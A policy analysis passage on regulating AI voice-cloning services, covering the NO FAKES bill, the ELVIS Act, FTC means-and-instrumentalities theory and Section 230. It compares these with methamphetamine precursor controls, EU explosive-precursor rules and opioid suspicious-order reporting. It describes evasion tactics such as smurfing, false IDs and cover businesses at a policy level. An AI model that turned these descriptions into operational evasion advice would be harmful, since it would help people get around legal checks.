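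Critics object mainly to these removal rules. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology industry group, told Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) that the bill gives platforms a financial reason to remove lawful material. *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026), an appeal from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls the bill another layer of internet censorship. In committee, senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz, Eric Schmitt and Alex Padilla raised concerns, mostly about speech. Padilla acknowledged the latest draft was much better, but wanted obligations suited to different kinds of service, such as music streaming and video games.

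The bill's text partly supports these critics. A user who wants to contest a removal must provide a notarized signature, disclose contact details and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. A parodist who posts anonymously may well give up. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, writes that the material goes back up if nobody sues within 14 days, but the reported text applies that procedure only when the platform "opts to" restore it, so a cautious platform could leave a lawful parody offline. However, the bill also penalizes people who knowingly send false notices, by at least $25,000 per notice.

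These objections apply only partly to verification. A consent check at a cloning service would not remove anything from the internet, but it could stop a satirist from making a clone, because politicians are unlikely to record a consent statement for a parody. A consent rule would need its own exception for satire, and services would then have to judge whether a customer's satire was genuine.

The committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June. It also adopted an amendment limiting liability for clones that coincidentally resemble someone who is not famous. The bill's supporters include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, YouTube and TikTok. On 30 September Cruz blocked the bill on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which links the move to his long dispute with Blackburn over how to regulate AI. The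 bill has not become law.

### Tennessee's ELVIS Act and other state laws

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, was a model for the federal NO FAKES bill. It protects everyone's voice, famous or not, and allows lawsuits against people who knowingly publish an unauthorised clone. It also covers tools whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorisation. Unlike the federal bill, it has no notice and counter-notice system. NO FAKES would override some future state laws on replicas but not the ELVIS Act, which existed before the bill's cut-off date of 2 January 2025.

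The Consumer Federation of America has asked Tennessee's attorney general to investigate Speechify under the Act. It cites the Obama product and Speechify's marketing, which invited customers to "sample" the voice of a loved one. It argues that Speechify knows, or at least should know, that people are cloning voices without authorisation. However, the group's own summary of the Act describes a standard of knowledge, which is harder to meet than "should know". Speechify could reply that it had no way of knowing which customers had lied. A law that depends on knowledge gives a company little reason to question its customers, because their answers might make it liable.

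The federation also cites digital forgery laws in Pennsylvania and Washington. It reads Pennsylvania's law as punishing anyone who creates and distributes a forged likeness without consent, with felony charges when someone uses it for fraud. Washington's law requires an intent to defraud, harass, threaten or intimidate, or some other unlawful purpose, and it exempts "interactive computer services", a term from federal internet law. Both laws apply much more clearly to Martin, who meant to deceive a bank, than to the company that sold him the software.

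### The Rytr order and the FTC's theory of dangerous tools

The FTC can act against a cloning company under existing law. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and courts have long held that a company can violate it by giving others the means to deceive the public. This theory, called "means and instrumentalities", could make a cloning service liable for its customers' scams, but the FTC now reads it narrowly.

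In September 2024 the commission used the theory against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. One feature drafted customer reviews, and the commission alleged that some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of them. Rytr settled, and the final order that December banned it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials. A year later the FTC, under new leadership, voted 2 to 0 to set the order aside with Rytr's agreement. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the decision as the agency's first step under the White House's AI Action Plan, which calls for a review of FTC orders that burden AI innovation.

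The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* recognises at least three situations in which the theory can apply: the supplier provides deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or has reason to know that the buyer will use the product to break the law. The order finds none of these in Rytr's case, noting that the review feature had honest uses and that the complaint never alleged that anyone had published the reviews. It also quotes a dissent by Andrew Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, arguing that the original theory would equally condemn makers of pencils, paper and printers.

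Speechify would have a strong defense against a claim based on that theory. Its software has obvious honest uses, including reading aloud to people with dyslexia, so it is hard to call inherently deceptive. The company learned from Consumer Reports' findings in 2025 that its safeguards were weak, but not which customers were scammers. Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block* concludes that the FTC now largely rejects holding providers of neutral tools liable for their customers' conduct. In 2024 the agency proposed a rule covering companies with reason to know that their products were being used for impersonation, but it has not adopted the proposal.

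The federation also argues in its complaint that Speechify itself deceived customers by presenting the easily bypassed script-reading step as a safeguard. The Rytr order leaves room for this claim about the company's own conduct, because the commission said it would still pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. However, a company could avoid this kind of claim by removing the script and promising nothing.

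The complaint also alleges that the lack of identity and consent checks is unfair. Under the FTC Act, an unfair practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The FTC found that the complaint against Rytr had not shown a likely injury. Speechify's critics can point to national losses from imposter scams, which Rytr's critics could not, but a regulator would probably want evidence of victims whose scam calls it could trace to Speechify.

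The FTC still uses the theory. In June 2026 it joined four states in suing a health association for allegedly giving others the means to mislead consumers about medical treatment, according to *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026). Frankfurt Kurnit's *The FTC's Active Listening Settlements* explains that the agency also used the theory against marketing firms that had supplied a media company with false claims about software that listened to people's conversations. The agency rejected the firms' argument that accepting general terms of service counted as opt-in consent. That reasoning is a problem for services that rely on a ticked box, since the person who ticks it may not be the speaker. But those firms made false claims themselves, whereas a cloning company mostly supplies a tool.

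State attorneys general can reach a different view because the Rytr order does not bind them or the courts that apply state consumer law. It is therefore important that the federation sent its complaint to the states as well as the FTC.

### Who creates the speech? Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. This is why a social network is usually not liable for a user's defamatory post. Whether Section 230 protects a cloning service depends on who provides the cloned speech. The customer supplies the sample and the script, but the company's software produces the audio.

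The federation argues that Speechify helps create the speech and so falls outside the protection. It relies on a 2008 decision against the flat-sharing site Roommates.com, in which a federal appeals court held that a site loses immunity for content it helped develop. It also cites *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which the same court allowed a claim that Snapchat's speed filter, which displayed how fast a user was travelling, encouraged dangerous driving. That claim concerned product design, and the federation says the missing consent checks are a design choice too.

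The Roommates.com decision could also support Speechify. The site lost protection partly because it made users answer questions about characteristics such as sex and family status, and the court said that offering neutral tools was not enough to make a site a developer of unlawful content. Speechify doesn't require users to write fraudulent scripts. But a fake distress call deceives as much through the voice as through the words, and Speechify's software produces the voice, so the federation's argument is stronger for a clone than for a typed message. Section 230 is also a poor defence to the claim about the script check, because Speechify itself presented the check to its customers.

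The federation's two fallback arguments are weaker. Section 230 preserves state laws that are consistent with it but blocks inconsistent ones, so the first argument still depends on whether Speechify helped create the speech. Section 230's exception for federal criminal law would not help a state bringing a consumer protection case.

Section 230 also has an exception for intellectual property law, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether it covers state likeness rights such as those in the ELVIS Act. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, has limited the exception to federal intellectual property, while the Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania, applied it to a state likeness claim against Facebook in 2021. The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right and be treated as an intellectual property law under Section 230, so platforms could not use Section 230 as a defense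 against claims under it.

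## What did controls on precursor chemicals achieve?

Controls on precursor chemicals apply at the sale, whereas the laws that apply to cloning mostly take effect after a clone exists, through labels, removal and damages. A precursor is a chemical with lawful uses that can also be made into an illegal drug or an explosive. Since the late 1980s, American sellers of the main ingredients of methamphetamine have had to keep records of their buyers, check their identities and, in some cases, refuse to sell to them. The measured effects differ sharply depending on whether authorities cut off a few large suppliers or checked millions of ordinary shoppers.

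### From bulk powder to the pharmacy counter

In the years these studies cover, American producers of methamphetamine relied mainly on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, decongestants used in cold medicines such as Sudafed. Making either one takes a complex industrial process, so production is concentrated among few manufacturers (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*), which made the ingredients an attractive target for controls. An official of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) who worked on the first draft law told PBS that methamphetamine suited this approach because it depended on relatively few chemicals with relatively few legitimate uses. That description fit bulk powder better than cold tablets, which millions of people buy.

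Congress began with the powder and took 18 years to reach the tablets on the pharmacy shelf.

| Law | In force | What it controlled | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act of 1988 | 1989 | Wholesale sales of bulk powder, through records open to the police | Tablets and other finished medicines |
| Domestic Chemical Diversion Control Act of 1993 | 1994 | Ephedrine tablets; distributors, importers and exporters had to register | Pseudoephedrine tablets |
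| Comprehensive Methamphetamine Control Act of 1996 | 1996–97 | Larger sales of medicines containing either ingredient | Blister packs |
| Methamphetamine Anti-Proliferation Act of 2000 | 2000 | The same medicines, with a 9-gram threshold | Blister packs |
| Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 | 2006 | All retail sales, through limits per buyer, identity checks and a logbook | Many buyers, each under the limit |

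Producers responded to each of the first four laws by switching to whatever was still unregulated. DEA's *Combination Ephedrine and Pseudoephedrine Drug Products Are Being Seized* describes a dramatic change in the ingredients found at illegal laboratories shortly after record-keeping rules for ephedrine tablets took effect in April 1994. According to a later DEA case record, the 1993 Act increased diversion of pseudoephedrine tablets, which led Congress to pass the 1996 Act.

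States restricted retail sales of medicines containing pseudoephedrine before Congress did. In 2004 Oklahoma became the first to require photo identification and a log of all sales, and by November 2005 more than 30 other states had passed retail controls. The federal Act of 2005 then set a national minimum. Customers must ask for the medicine at the counter, show identification, and enter their name, address, and the date and time in a logbook. The seller checks the entry against the identification and may sell each customer no more than 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine a day. Customers may buy no more than 9 grams a month. The Congressional Research Service's *Methamphetamine* notes that the Act also limited imports and directed the government to work with Mexico against smuggling.

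Sellers don't ask buyers what the medicine is for, so the retail rule combines an identity check with a quota. The check exists mainly to enforce the quota.

Wholesalers have a broader duty. DEA's *Combination Ephedrine and Pseudoephedrine Drug Products Are Used in Illicit Methamphetamine Manufacture* (2025) reminds them that they must know their customers and see proof of identity. They must also report suspicious activity, such as an extraordinary quantity or an unusual method of payment or delivery, to the local DEA office as soon as practicable, and in writing within 15 days. Supplying the chemicals is a crime if the seller has "reasonable cause to believe" that the buyer will make drugs from them, so a seller who ignores obvious warning signs cannot avoid liability by claiming not to know.

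### The collapse of 1995

The most dramatic success came in 1995, when the DEA moved against two companies that were supplying large amounts of precursor to illegal producers. Court documents described one of them, Xpressive Looks, as the major supplier of pseudoephedrine tablets to the Riverside area of California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Drug Makers Buying Up Sinus Pills From Stores*.

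Dobkin and Nicosia found in *The War on Drugs* (2009) that after controls on precursor chemicals, the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions involving amphetamines dropped by half, admissions for treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests approached their old levels within 18 months.

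Few drug enforcement actions have had effects this large. Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes the paper's conclusion, which attributes the success to "a highly concentrated input supply market" and warns that it may be hard to repeat for drugs with less centralised sources.

Other researchers attribute the same collapse to a law. James Cunningham and Lon-Mu Liu studied the federal rules in several papers using interrupted time series, a method that projects the trend from before a rule took effect and compares it with what happened afterwards. *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025), a systematic review of 26 studies, summarises their results. Cunningham and Liu date the effect of the 1993 Act to 1995. Methamphetamine-related hospital admissions then fell by 48% in California, 52% in Nevada and 71% in Arizona,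 and purity across the continental United States fell by about 68 percentage points. For California, Dobkin and Nicosia found that admissions fell by 50% and purity by 70 percentage points.

The two sets of figures almost certainly describe one event. The review nevertheless lists the 1993 Act and the supplier closures as separate interventions and counts both as effective, which overstates the success of precursor control. Seizures and blocked shipments are a third possible explanation. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* reports that over 18 months ending in 1995 the DEA and foreign officials blocked or seized an estimated 200 tons of ephedrine on its way to drug cartels. The three explanations may overlap, because a law that makes distributors register and keep records helps investigators find those who divert their stock.

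Cunningham and Liu found that the effects of the other federal laws depended heavily on whether a rule covered what large producers were using at the time. The 1988 Act preceded a 35% fall in hospital admissions in California. The first phase of the 1996 Act, which covered products that large producers seldom used, had no measurable effect on admissions, arrests, price or purity. After the second phase, in 1997, admissions fell by 25% to 77% in three western states, then partly rebounded after a year. The Act of 2000 did not reduce the supply or use of methamphetamine on any measure studied, and other researchers linked it to purer, cheaper methamphetamine.

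An interrupted time series cannot rule out that another event in the same month caused the change. Many of these papers therefore check whether heroin, cocaine or alcohol cases changed at the same time, and usually those cases did not. Giommoni and colleagues still judged seven of the 26 studies to be at high risk of bias from outside events. They also want some of the largest findings tested in other countries. For example, after a 2006 American rule on one chemical used in processing cocaine, the price of cocaine in the United States doubled and the share of people reporting use in the past year fell by 32%. Other countries import cocaine from the same region, so if the rule caused these changes, their markets should show a similar disruption.

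### What the retail limits did

Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg's study of the retail limits has a stronger design because 35 states adopted them on different dates between 2004 and 2006. Comparing early and late adopters can separate the laws' effect from national trends. The economists used monthly state data on laboratories the police found, the price and purity of drugs undercover agents bought, positive workplace and hospital drug tests, and arrests.

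One study estimated that controls on precursor chemicals reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%. The number of small laboratories fell the most, so domestic production fell by less, about 25%. The study found no evidence of a change in quality-adjusted prices, positive drug tests or drug arrests. It concluded that users were getting methamphetamine made outside their state, which fits DEA evidence that imports from Mexico rose at about the same time.

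Freylejer and Orr (2023), as summarised by Giommoni and colleagues, estimated that the controls roughly doubled or tripled the cost of producing methamphetamine in the United States, but that Mexican supply offset 62% to 83% of the price rise this would otherwise have caused. The imported share of the market rose from around 60% to between 75% and 85% in areas nearest the border. Unlike Dobkin and his co-authors, Freylejer and Orr found that prices rose, by 30% to 55% depending on the distance from Mexico. Both studies found that imports weakened the policy.

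Having fewer laboratories is a benefit even if drug use stays the same, because small laboratories catch fire, poison the people living with them and leave toxic waste. *Drug Control* (2013), by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, cites DEA data showing that laboratories affected more than 21,000 children between 2002 and 2011. Tennessee took 1,625 children from homes with laboratories in five years, and their foster care cost about $70 million.

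The laws may also have increased crime. D'Este (2021), in *Breaking the crystal methamphetamine economy*, found that property and violent crime were around 3–4% higher for up to seven months after the restrictions. The evidence was stronger for counties that had had laboratories.

None of these studies isolates the effect of asking for identification. States usually adopted purchase limits, identity checks, logbooks and locked cabinets together or in quick succession, so Dobkin and his colleagues dated each state's law from whichever measure came first. The 36% is therefore an estimate for the whole package. Giommoni and his colleagues, in their review, criticise nearly all of the literature for treating each regulation as a single action. A quota requires some way of recognising repeat customers, but no study in this group shows what identity checks would have achieved without a quota.

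### One shared logbook, and the buyers who beat it

With paper logbooks, each shop has a record of only its own sales, so a buyer who has reached the limit at one pharmacy could go to another. The National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx) addresses this problem with a shared database. The seller enters the customer's details, and the system adds up that person's purchases across all participating shops and states and alerts the seller to stop the sale if it would exceed the limit. A seller threatened with violence can override the alert. Manufacturers of pseudoephedrine pay for the system, which 17 states were using by December 2012.

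In 2011, when 11 states were taking part, NPLEx logged about 15.5 million purchases and 435,000 blocked sales, or just under 3% of attempts. Some blocked customers were buying for a methamphetamine laboratory. Others may have been parents with two sick children who did not know the purchase limit. The system also blocks people who are under age or have a conviction for making methamphetamine. The published totals don't separate these groups, so they can't be used to work out how many offenders the system stopped or its rate of false positives.

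Laboratory incidents (seizures of laboratories, dump sites and equipment) rose in the states that had tracked sales the longest. Between 2007 and 2011, they rose from 310 to 1,758 in Kentucky, from 114 to 1,006 in Oklahoma and from 603 to 2,326 in Tennessee. Oklahoma and Tennessee had begun electronic tracking in 2006 and Kentucky in 2008. Nationally, incidents fell from over 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007, then rose above 15,000 in 2010. Officials blamed a simpler small-scale production method and organised buying. Tracking did not prevent the rise in the three states. It may have slowed it, but GAO did not estimate what would have happened there without tracking.

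The organised buying is a form of structuring, as when bank customers split payments to stay under a reporting threshold. Structuring by a group is called smurfing. An organiser recruits people to buy the legal maximum at several shops, then pools the boxes. According to GAO, recruits included students, homeless people and the elderly, and a box that cost $7 or less could sell for $30 to $100. A database that tracks each person's total would not block these purchases, because each is within the limit and every document may be genuine.

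Some groups used false identities too. In 2012 a traffic stop in Tennessee exposed a ring of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false IDs to buy over 664 grams of pseudoephedrine in nine months. The tracking system had blocked one transaction. Eight people using their own IDs could have bought about 650 grams in that time without exceeding the federal monthly limit. At that pace, the false IDs added little to what the ring could buy, but they hid who was buying.

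False names also damage the records. An advisory board of federal and local drug officials told GAO that fake IDs were "corrupting" the databases, so much that prosecutors preferred to have eyewitnesses and surveillance before bringing charges. This takes away part of what police value most in a log, which is its help with investigations. In Iowa, officials used NPLEx records to estimate how much pseudoephedrine a suspect had diverted and to decide which shops' security video to collect. A task force in Tennessee put a watch on a known suspect, received an email when that person bought pseudoephedrine, and found that the suspect had sold it to a producer in Mississippi.

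Blocking sales can also hinder investigations. Before switching to NPLEx, Indiana and Tennessee used systems that recorded excess purchases without blocking them. Each excess purchase was an offence and could justify a search warrant. NPLEx blocked these purchases at the counter, and officers said it then took longer to identify and investigate would-be offenders. A regulator who wants both to prevent misuse and to generate investigative leads has to decide which customers to refuse and which to monitor.

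Smurfing also supplied large producers. The Department of Justice's *Pseudoephedrine Smurfing Fuels Surge in Large-Scale Methamphetamine Production in California* reported that production in the state's biggest laboratories had increased since 2007 because of organised buying. Many Mexican producers moved north in 2008 and early 2009, most likely because pseudoephedrine had become easier to get in California than at home. The rules were meant for small producers, and large ones could still buy up the retail supply through intermediaries.

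### Requiring a prescription

Oregon, from July 2006, and Mississippi, from July 2010, went further and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine. A prescriber had to decide whether the customer had a medical reason to buy it, a check the logbook lacked.

Laboratory incidents in Mississippi fell by 66% from their peak, to about 321 in 2011. In Oregon they fell by nearly 63% between 2004 and 2005, before the prescription rule, and continued to fall afterwards. Neither decline proves much on its own, because incidents also fell in neighbouring states. From 2005 to 2011 they fell by between 76% and 94% in all of Oregon's neighbours, none of which adopted the rule. From 2009 to 2011 they fell by more than half in all of Mississippi's neighbours except Tennessee. Reporting also changed, because local police lost an incentive to report laboratories when the DEA ran out of money to clean them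 up from February to October 2011.

Statistical studies have found a reduction in Mississippi, but their results for Oregon conflict. In GAO's model, which adjusted for other differences between states, Oregon's rule was associated with a fall of over 90% in the rate of incidents. A 2012 study by Cunningham and co-authors found no effect in Oregon, which they attributed to how few laboratories were left. The same study put the reduction in Mississippi at about 50%. A separate study by Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker compared Mississippi with a "synthetic" Mississippi, a weighted combination of other states chosen to resemble it before the rule. The published version put the reduction at 77%, according to Giommoni and his colleagues. The study found no effect on the price of methamphetamine, and the three researchers thought use was unlikely to change much because production could move out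 of state.

Buyers also crossed state lines. Over about ten months in 2011 and 2012, NPLEx or its software recorded more than 30,000 purchases in neighbouring states by people with Oregon identification. After tracking began in the states around Mississippi, people with Mississippi identification made more than 172,000 purchases there. Some of these buyers were probably ordinary patients avoiding a doctor's appointment. Whenever Oregon's narcotics officers could trace a laboratory's pseudoephedrine, it had come from another state. Arkansas and Alabama later passed laws that in effect applied Mississippi's rule to Mississippi residents who shopped there.

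Honest customers had to change their habits too. Sales and prescriptions in Mississippi, excluding Walmart, fell from about 749,000 units in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011. Nobody knows how much of that fall came from reduced diversion and how much from people with colds going without. Sales of the main alternative did not rise in a way that suggested people had switched. State boards and patient groups reported few or no complaints, but no one had surveyed consumers. Both states returned the medicine to over-the-counter sale in January 2022.

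### Production moves, and so do ingredients

Mexico tightened its own controls on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine from 2005 and banned both in 2008. According to the Department of Justice, producers there then received the two chemicals from China and India through Africa, Europe and South America under false labels. Some producers imported related chemicals that Mexican law did not yet cover, and others switched to methods that needed neither ingredient.

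The effects of the Mexican measures that Giommoni and his colleagues reviewed varied widely. After the authorities closed one company in 2007, admissions for methamphetamine treatment fell by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas, and reported past-month use in the United States fell by 45%. The prescription requirement introduced that September had no measurable effect in either country. After the 2008 ban, treatment admissions fell by 15% in Mexico and did not change in the United States. The later rules had less left to affect because the closure had already disrupted supply.

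Controls elsewhere sometimes helped larger criminal groups. After the Czech Republic tightened its rules in 2009, arrests and non-fatal poisonings did not fall. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, by Petruželka and Barták (2020), describes organised crime taking a larger part in a market that had consisted mostly of small producers. In Canada, hospital admissions rose by about 20% after each of the last two phases of new wholesale rules in 2003 and 2004. Queensland, Australia, introduced a shared sales record for pharmacies, similar to NPLEx, in 2005. One study found no significant change in offences for producing methamphetamine but more arrests for supplying it, which could mean that the records helped the police or only that the police were paying more attention.

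### A few suppliers against many buyers

Of the 37 interventions in the review by Giommoni and colleagues, 14 were effective. These included both closures of diverting companies and five of the ten rules on wholesale sales, but only seven of the 25 retail measures. Several of those seven reduced the number of laboratories without affecting price or use. The comparison exaggerates the advantage of closures, because researchers are more likely to study a closure that visibly disrupted the market, and because the 1995 collapse counts as a success for both a closure and a law. Even so, the pattern is consistent across several countries and methods.

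One reason is that closing a company that supplies much of the illegal market can remove a large share of production, and producers then need months to find another source. Turning away one shopper removes a few grams, and the organiser can recruit someone else the same afternoon. Another reason is that distributors are easier to check thoroughly. Investigators can audit a few dozen of them in depth, including their customers' addresses and order histories, but a pharmacy clerk has perhaps a minute with each of hundreds of customers, most of whom have colds.

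Closing a company is also different from making it check its customers, because some suppliers knew exactly who was buying. According to DEA (2026), agents in Operation Northern Star arrested six executives of three Canadian chemical companies who had sold pseudoephedrine in bulk to American producers with full knowledge of its purpose. Those executives would have learned nothing new from an identity check. Verification duties work through sellers who are willing to comply, and authorities have to find the unwilling ones through inspections, undercover purchases and prosecutions. None of the reviewed studies examined enforcement in depth, so it is unknown how much of each law's effect depended on this kind of enforcement.

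The supplier effect was also temporary. Giommoni and colleagues found that most effects on methamphetamine lasted between four months and two years. Effects lasted longer for heroin and cocaine, whose producers have fewer substitute chemicals and cannot move as easily. A few months of scarcity can still prevent many overdoses and hospital stays, but regulators have to act again each time producers find a new source.

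### Explosives: one purchase may be enough

European controls on explosive precursors deal with much rarer offenders, who may need to buy only once. Regulation (EU) 2019/1148, the main law since February 2021, bars members of the public from buying or possessing certain chemicals above set concentrations. A country may license individuals to buy some of these chemicals at higher concentrations, up to a limit, after considering the person's need, the alternatives, the storage arrangements and any criminal record.

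A shop selling to a licence holder must check the licence and the person's identity. If the customer claims to be a business, the seller must ask for proof of identity, the company's name, address and tax number, and the intended use of the product. The seller need not repeat these checks for a year if the orders stay much the same, but must keep the information for 18 months. The regulation replaced a 2013 law and removed the option that law gave countries to simply register buyers.

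Sellers must report suspicious transactions to a national contact point within 24 hours. Warning signs include a customer who cannot plausibly explain the intended use, wants unusual quantities or combinations, refuses to show identification or insists on an unusual way of paying. Online marketplaces must help ensure that their sellers know and follow the rules. They must also have procedures for detecting suspicious transactions and report them within the same 24 hours. A marketplace can see a buyer's orders from several sellers, even if it never handles the product.

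A customer with a prepared story can pass a purpose check. Before bombing Oslo in 2011, Anders Behring Breivik set up a farm business, which made his purchases of fertiliser look ordinary. The commission that investigated the attack reported in 2012 that Norwegian customs had also passed his name to the security service after he bought a small amount of chemicals from Poland, but the service did not follow it up in time. The attack happened before the European rules took effect, so it does not test them, but a seller's report still depends on someone following it up.

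A 2017 European Commission review of the earlier regulation concluded that the rules had helped reduce the threat. It found that fewer of the restricted chemicals were on sale, partly because some shops had stopped stocking them, and that the authorities were receiving more reports of suspicious transactions. Reduced availability is relevant evidence, since a chemical that shops no longer stock is harder for everyone to buy. Reports could have risen because there were more suspicious customers, or because shop staff were better trained or more anxious. The 2019 regulation requires countries to supply annual figures on reports, thefts, licences and inspections, which will measure how much activity there is under the rules.

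Attacks prevented are much harder to count. Bombings are so rare that a few years with or without one can't show whether a rule works. Someone who fails to get a chemical may give up, find a substitute, buy it in another country or use a knife or vehicle instead, and usually nobody learns which. Police may know of plots that a seller's report exposed, but they publish few details, and those cases don't include people the rules deterred before they tried to buy. Methamphetamine researchers, by contrast, could at least follow prices and hospital admissions every month.

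*Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks by Restricting Access to Explosive Precursor Chemicals* (2018), a study by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine for the Department of Homeland Security, recommended concentrating on retail sales, especially online. It also recommended addressing several chemicals together, to keep attackers from simply switching from one to another. The methamphetamine studies suggest the opposite of this emphasis on retail, but a drug laboratory needs a steady supply, whereas a bomber may need only one small order. The study committee compared a ban on sales to the public, licensing, and a registry of purchases, but chose none of them and asked the department for a more detailed and rigorous analysis first.

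## What did suspicious order reporting achieve in the opioid trade?

Federal rules have long required drug distributors to look out for orders suggesting that a pharmacy is feeding the black market. These rules did not stop three distributors (AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson) from sending West Virginia more than 900 million doses of the opioid painkillers hydrocodone and oxycodone between 2005 and 2016, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018). The state had the highest overdose death rate in the United States. Controls on drug ingredients had worked best when investigators could concentrate on a few large suppliers, and the American trade in prescription opioids seemed to suit the same approach because these three companies control about 85% of the country's drug supply.

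### Report the order, then refuse it or investigate

Under the federal regulation 21 CFR 1301.74, a distributor must make a good-faith inquiry to confirm that a buyer holds a DEA or state registration before selling it a controlled drug. Paragraph (b) also requires the distributor to run a system for spotting suspicious orders and to tell the local DEA office when it discovers one. Suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from a normal pattern.

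The identity check did little in the cases that follow, because the pharmacies were licensed businesses with known owners and addresses. Distributors had to judge what the pharmacies were doing with the pills.

The DEA added a second duty in 2007, when it revoked the registration of a wholesaler called Southwood. A distributor that reports a suspicious order must also either refuse to ship it or investigate, and may ship only if it finds that the pills are unlikely to reach the black market.

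The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained both duties in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2017). Masters, another wholesaler, had software that used each pharmacy's highest monthly total over the previous six months as its limit. If that total was 10,000 tablets, the software held any order that took the pharmacy's 30-day total past 10,000. Staff then had to call the pharmacy, check its explanation, and obtain a list of everything it had dispensed in the latest month. A limit like this can catch a sudden increase, but a pharmacy that has always bought too much will look normal.

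Masters' staff often skipped the investigation. They deleted some held orders and reduced others until they no longer triggered the hold, then shipped the reduced orders without telling the DEA. One pharmacy said it needed large amounts of oxycodone because it served two small nursing homes, and nobody at Masters recorded the homes' names or asked how many residents they had. Employees also filled orders "with reservation" without telling the DEA about their doubts.

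The dispute was about how much evidence makes an order suspicious. An administrative judge thought Masters had to report an order only if its staff concluded that diversion, the movement of legal drugs into illegal channels, was likely. Masters had failed once by that standard. The head of the DEA ruled that suspicion requires far less evidence, so an order the software held was suspicious until somebody cleared it. Masters had failed hundreds of times by this second standard. The court agreed with the DEA and let it revoke the company's registration.

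The court relied only on the reporting duty, so it did not have to decide how far the duty to refuse or investigate extends. Congress wrote the reporting duty into statute in 2018 but left out the duty to refuse or investigate. The DEA's *Suspicious Orders of Controlled Substances* (2020) proposed adding the choice between refusing and investigating to the agency's regulations.

### Thirteen million doses for a town of 406 people

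Kermit, West Virginia, had 406 residents in 2010. Between 2006 and 2012, distributors sent one pharmacy there, Sav-Rite No. 1, about 13 million doses of hydrocodone and oxycodone. Four Rite Aid pharmacies in the same postal area each received between 1.5 million and 2.7 million doses over the longer period from 2006 to 2016.

McKesson, a major supplier at first, introduced a monitoring programme in May 2007 that limited each customer to 8,000 doses a month of hydrocodone and of several other drugs. That year it sent the Sav-Rite pharmacy an average of 9,650 hydrocodone pills a day, which came to 36 times the limit over a month.

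McKesson's staff flagged the pharmacy for follow-up that May. On 12 June the company's lawyer told the DEA that McKesson had made a first-level inquiry into all its customers except chain pharmacies and veterans' hospitals. But McKesson did not visit Sav-Rite and drop it as a customer until 14 November, and it shipped about 2 million more hydrocodone doses in the meantime. Its due diligence file on the pharmacy contained one document, a statement by the owner that he filled only legitimate prescriptions, which was a self-attestation like the box customers tick at a cloning service.

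McKesson's chief executive told Congress that the company's systems were not automated enough to flag the pharmacy quickly. That explains little, because employees had already noticed the problem and nobody enforced the existing limit.

After losing McKesson, Sav-Rite still got pills from other distributors. H.D. Smith, a regional distributor, supplied it with more than 1.3 million pills in 2008, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats. Another, Miami-Luken, delivered 5,624 pills that year for every resident of Kermit, as KALW (2018) reported, or roughly 2.3 million in total. Some of those may have gone to a second Sav-Rite that the same owner opened two miles away in 2008. Miami-Luken shipped 5.7 million pills to the two pharmacies between 2005 and 2011, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Continues to Expand Bipartisan Investigation into Alleged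 Pill Dumping*.

In March 2009 federal agents raided the second pharmacy and a clinic whose fraudulent prescriptions the owner had been filling. They left Sav-Rite No. 1 open for more than two years, and it received another one to two million doses in that time. The owner gave up its registration in February 2012 as part of a plea agreement and later received a six-month prison sentence.

The committee's staff chose Kermit and its other cases because the shipments were so extreme, and they caution that the distributors may have acted differently elsewhere. But the cases show how the system could fail even when the warning signs were obvious.

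### Sellers who set their own limits

No federal rule set the number of pills at which an order became suspicious. In 2007, the DEA told distributors that they were responsible for designing a system to detect suspicious orders and that it would not endorse any particular one. Distributors, who profited from the sales, therefore decided how much each customer could buy before anyone asked questions.

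In June 2008, Cardinal Health raised its hydrocodone limit for Hurley Drug, a pharmacy in the small town of Williamson, five times in two weeks. The limit rose fifteenfold, to 155,000 doses a month, and Cardinal's files contain no explanation. It stayed there for almost three years and blocked no orders, because it was far above what Hurley bought. In 2010 it was 14 times the pharmacy's average monthly purchases.

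Family Discount Pharmacy, in a community of 1,779 people, asked Cardinal for higher limits, saying it needed them because of closures and poor service at rival pharmacies. Cardinal could have checked those claims with a visit or a phone call, but there is no sign in its records that it did. In January 2010 it raised the pharmacy's hydrocodone limit from about 110,000 to 150,000 doses a month. A Cardinal employee later wrote about the delays caused by the old limit: "we were at risk of losing Family Discount as a customer."

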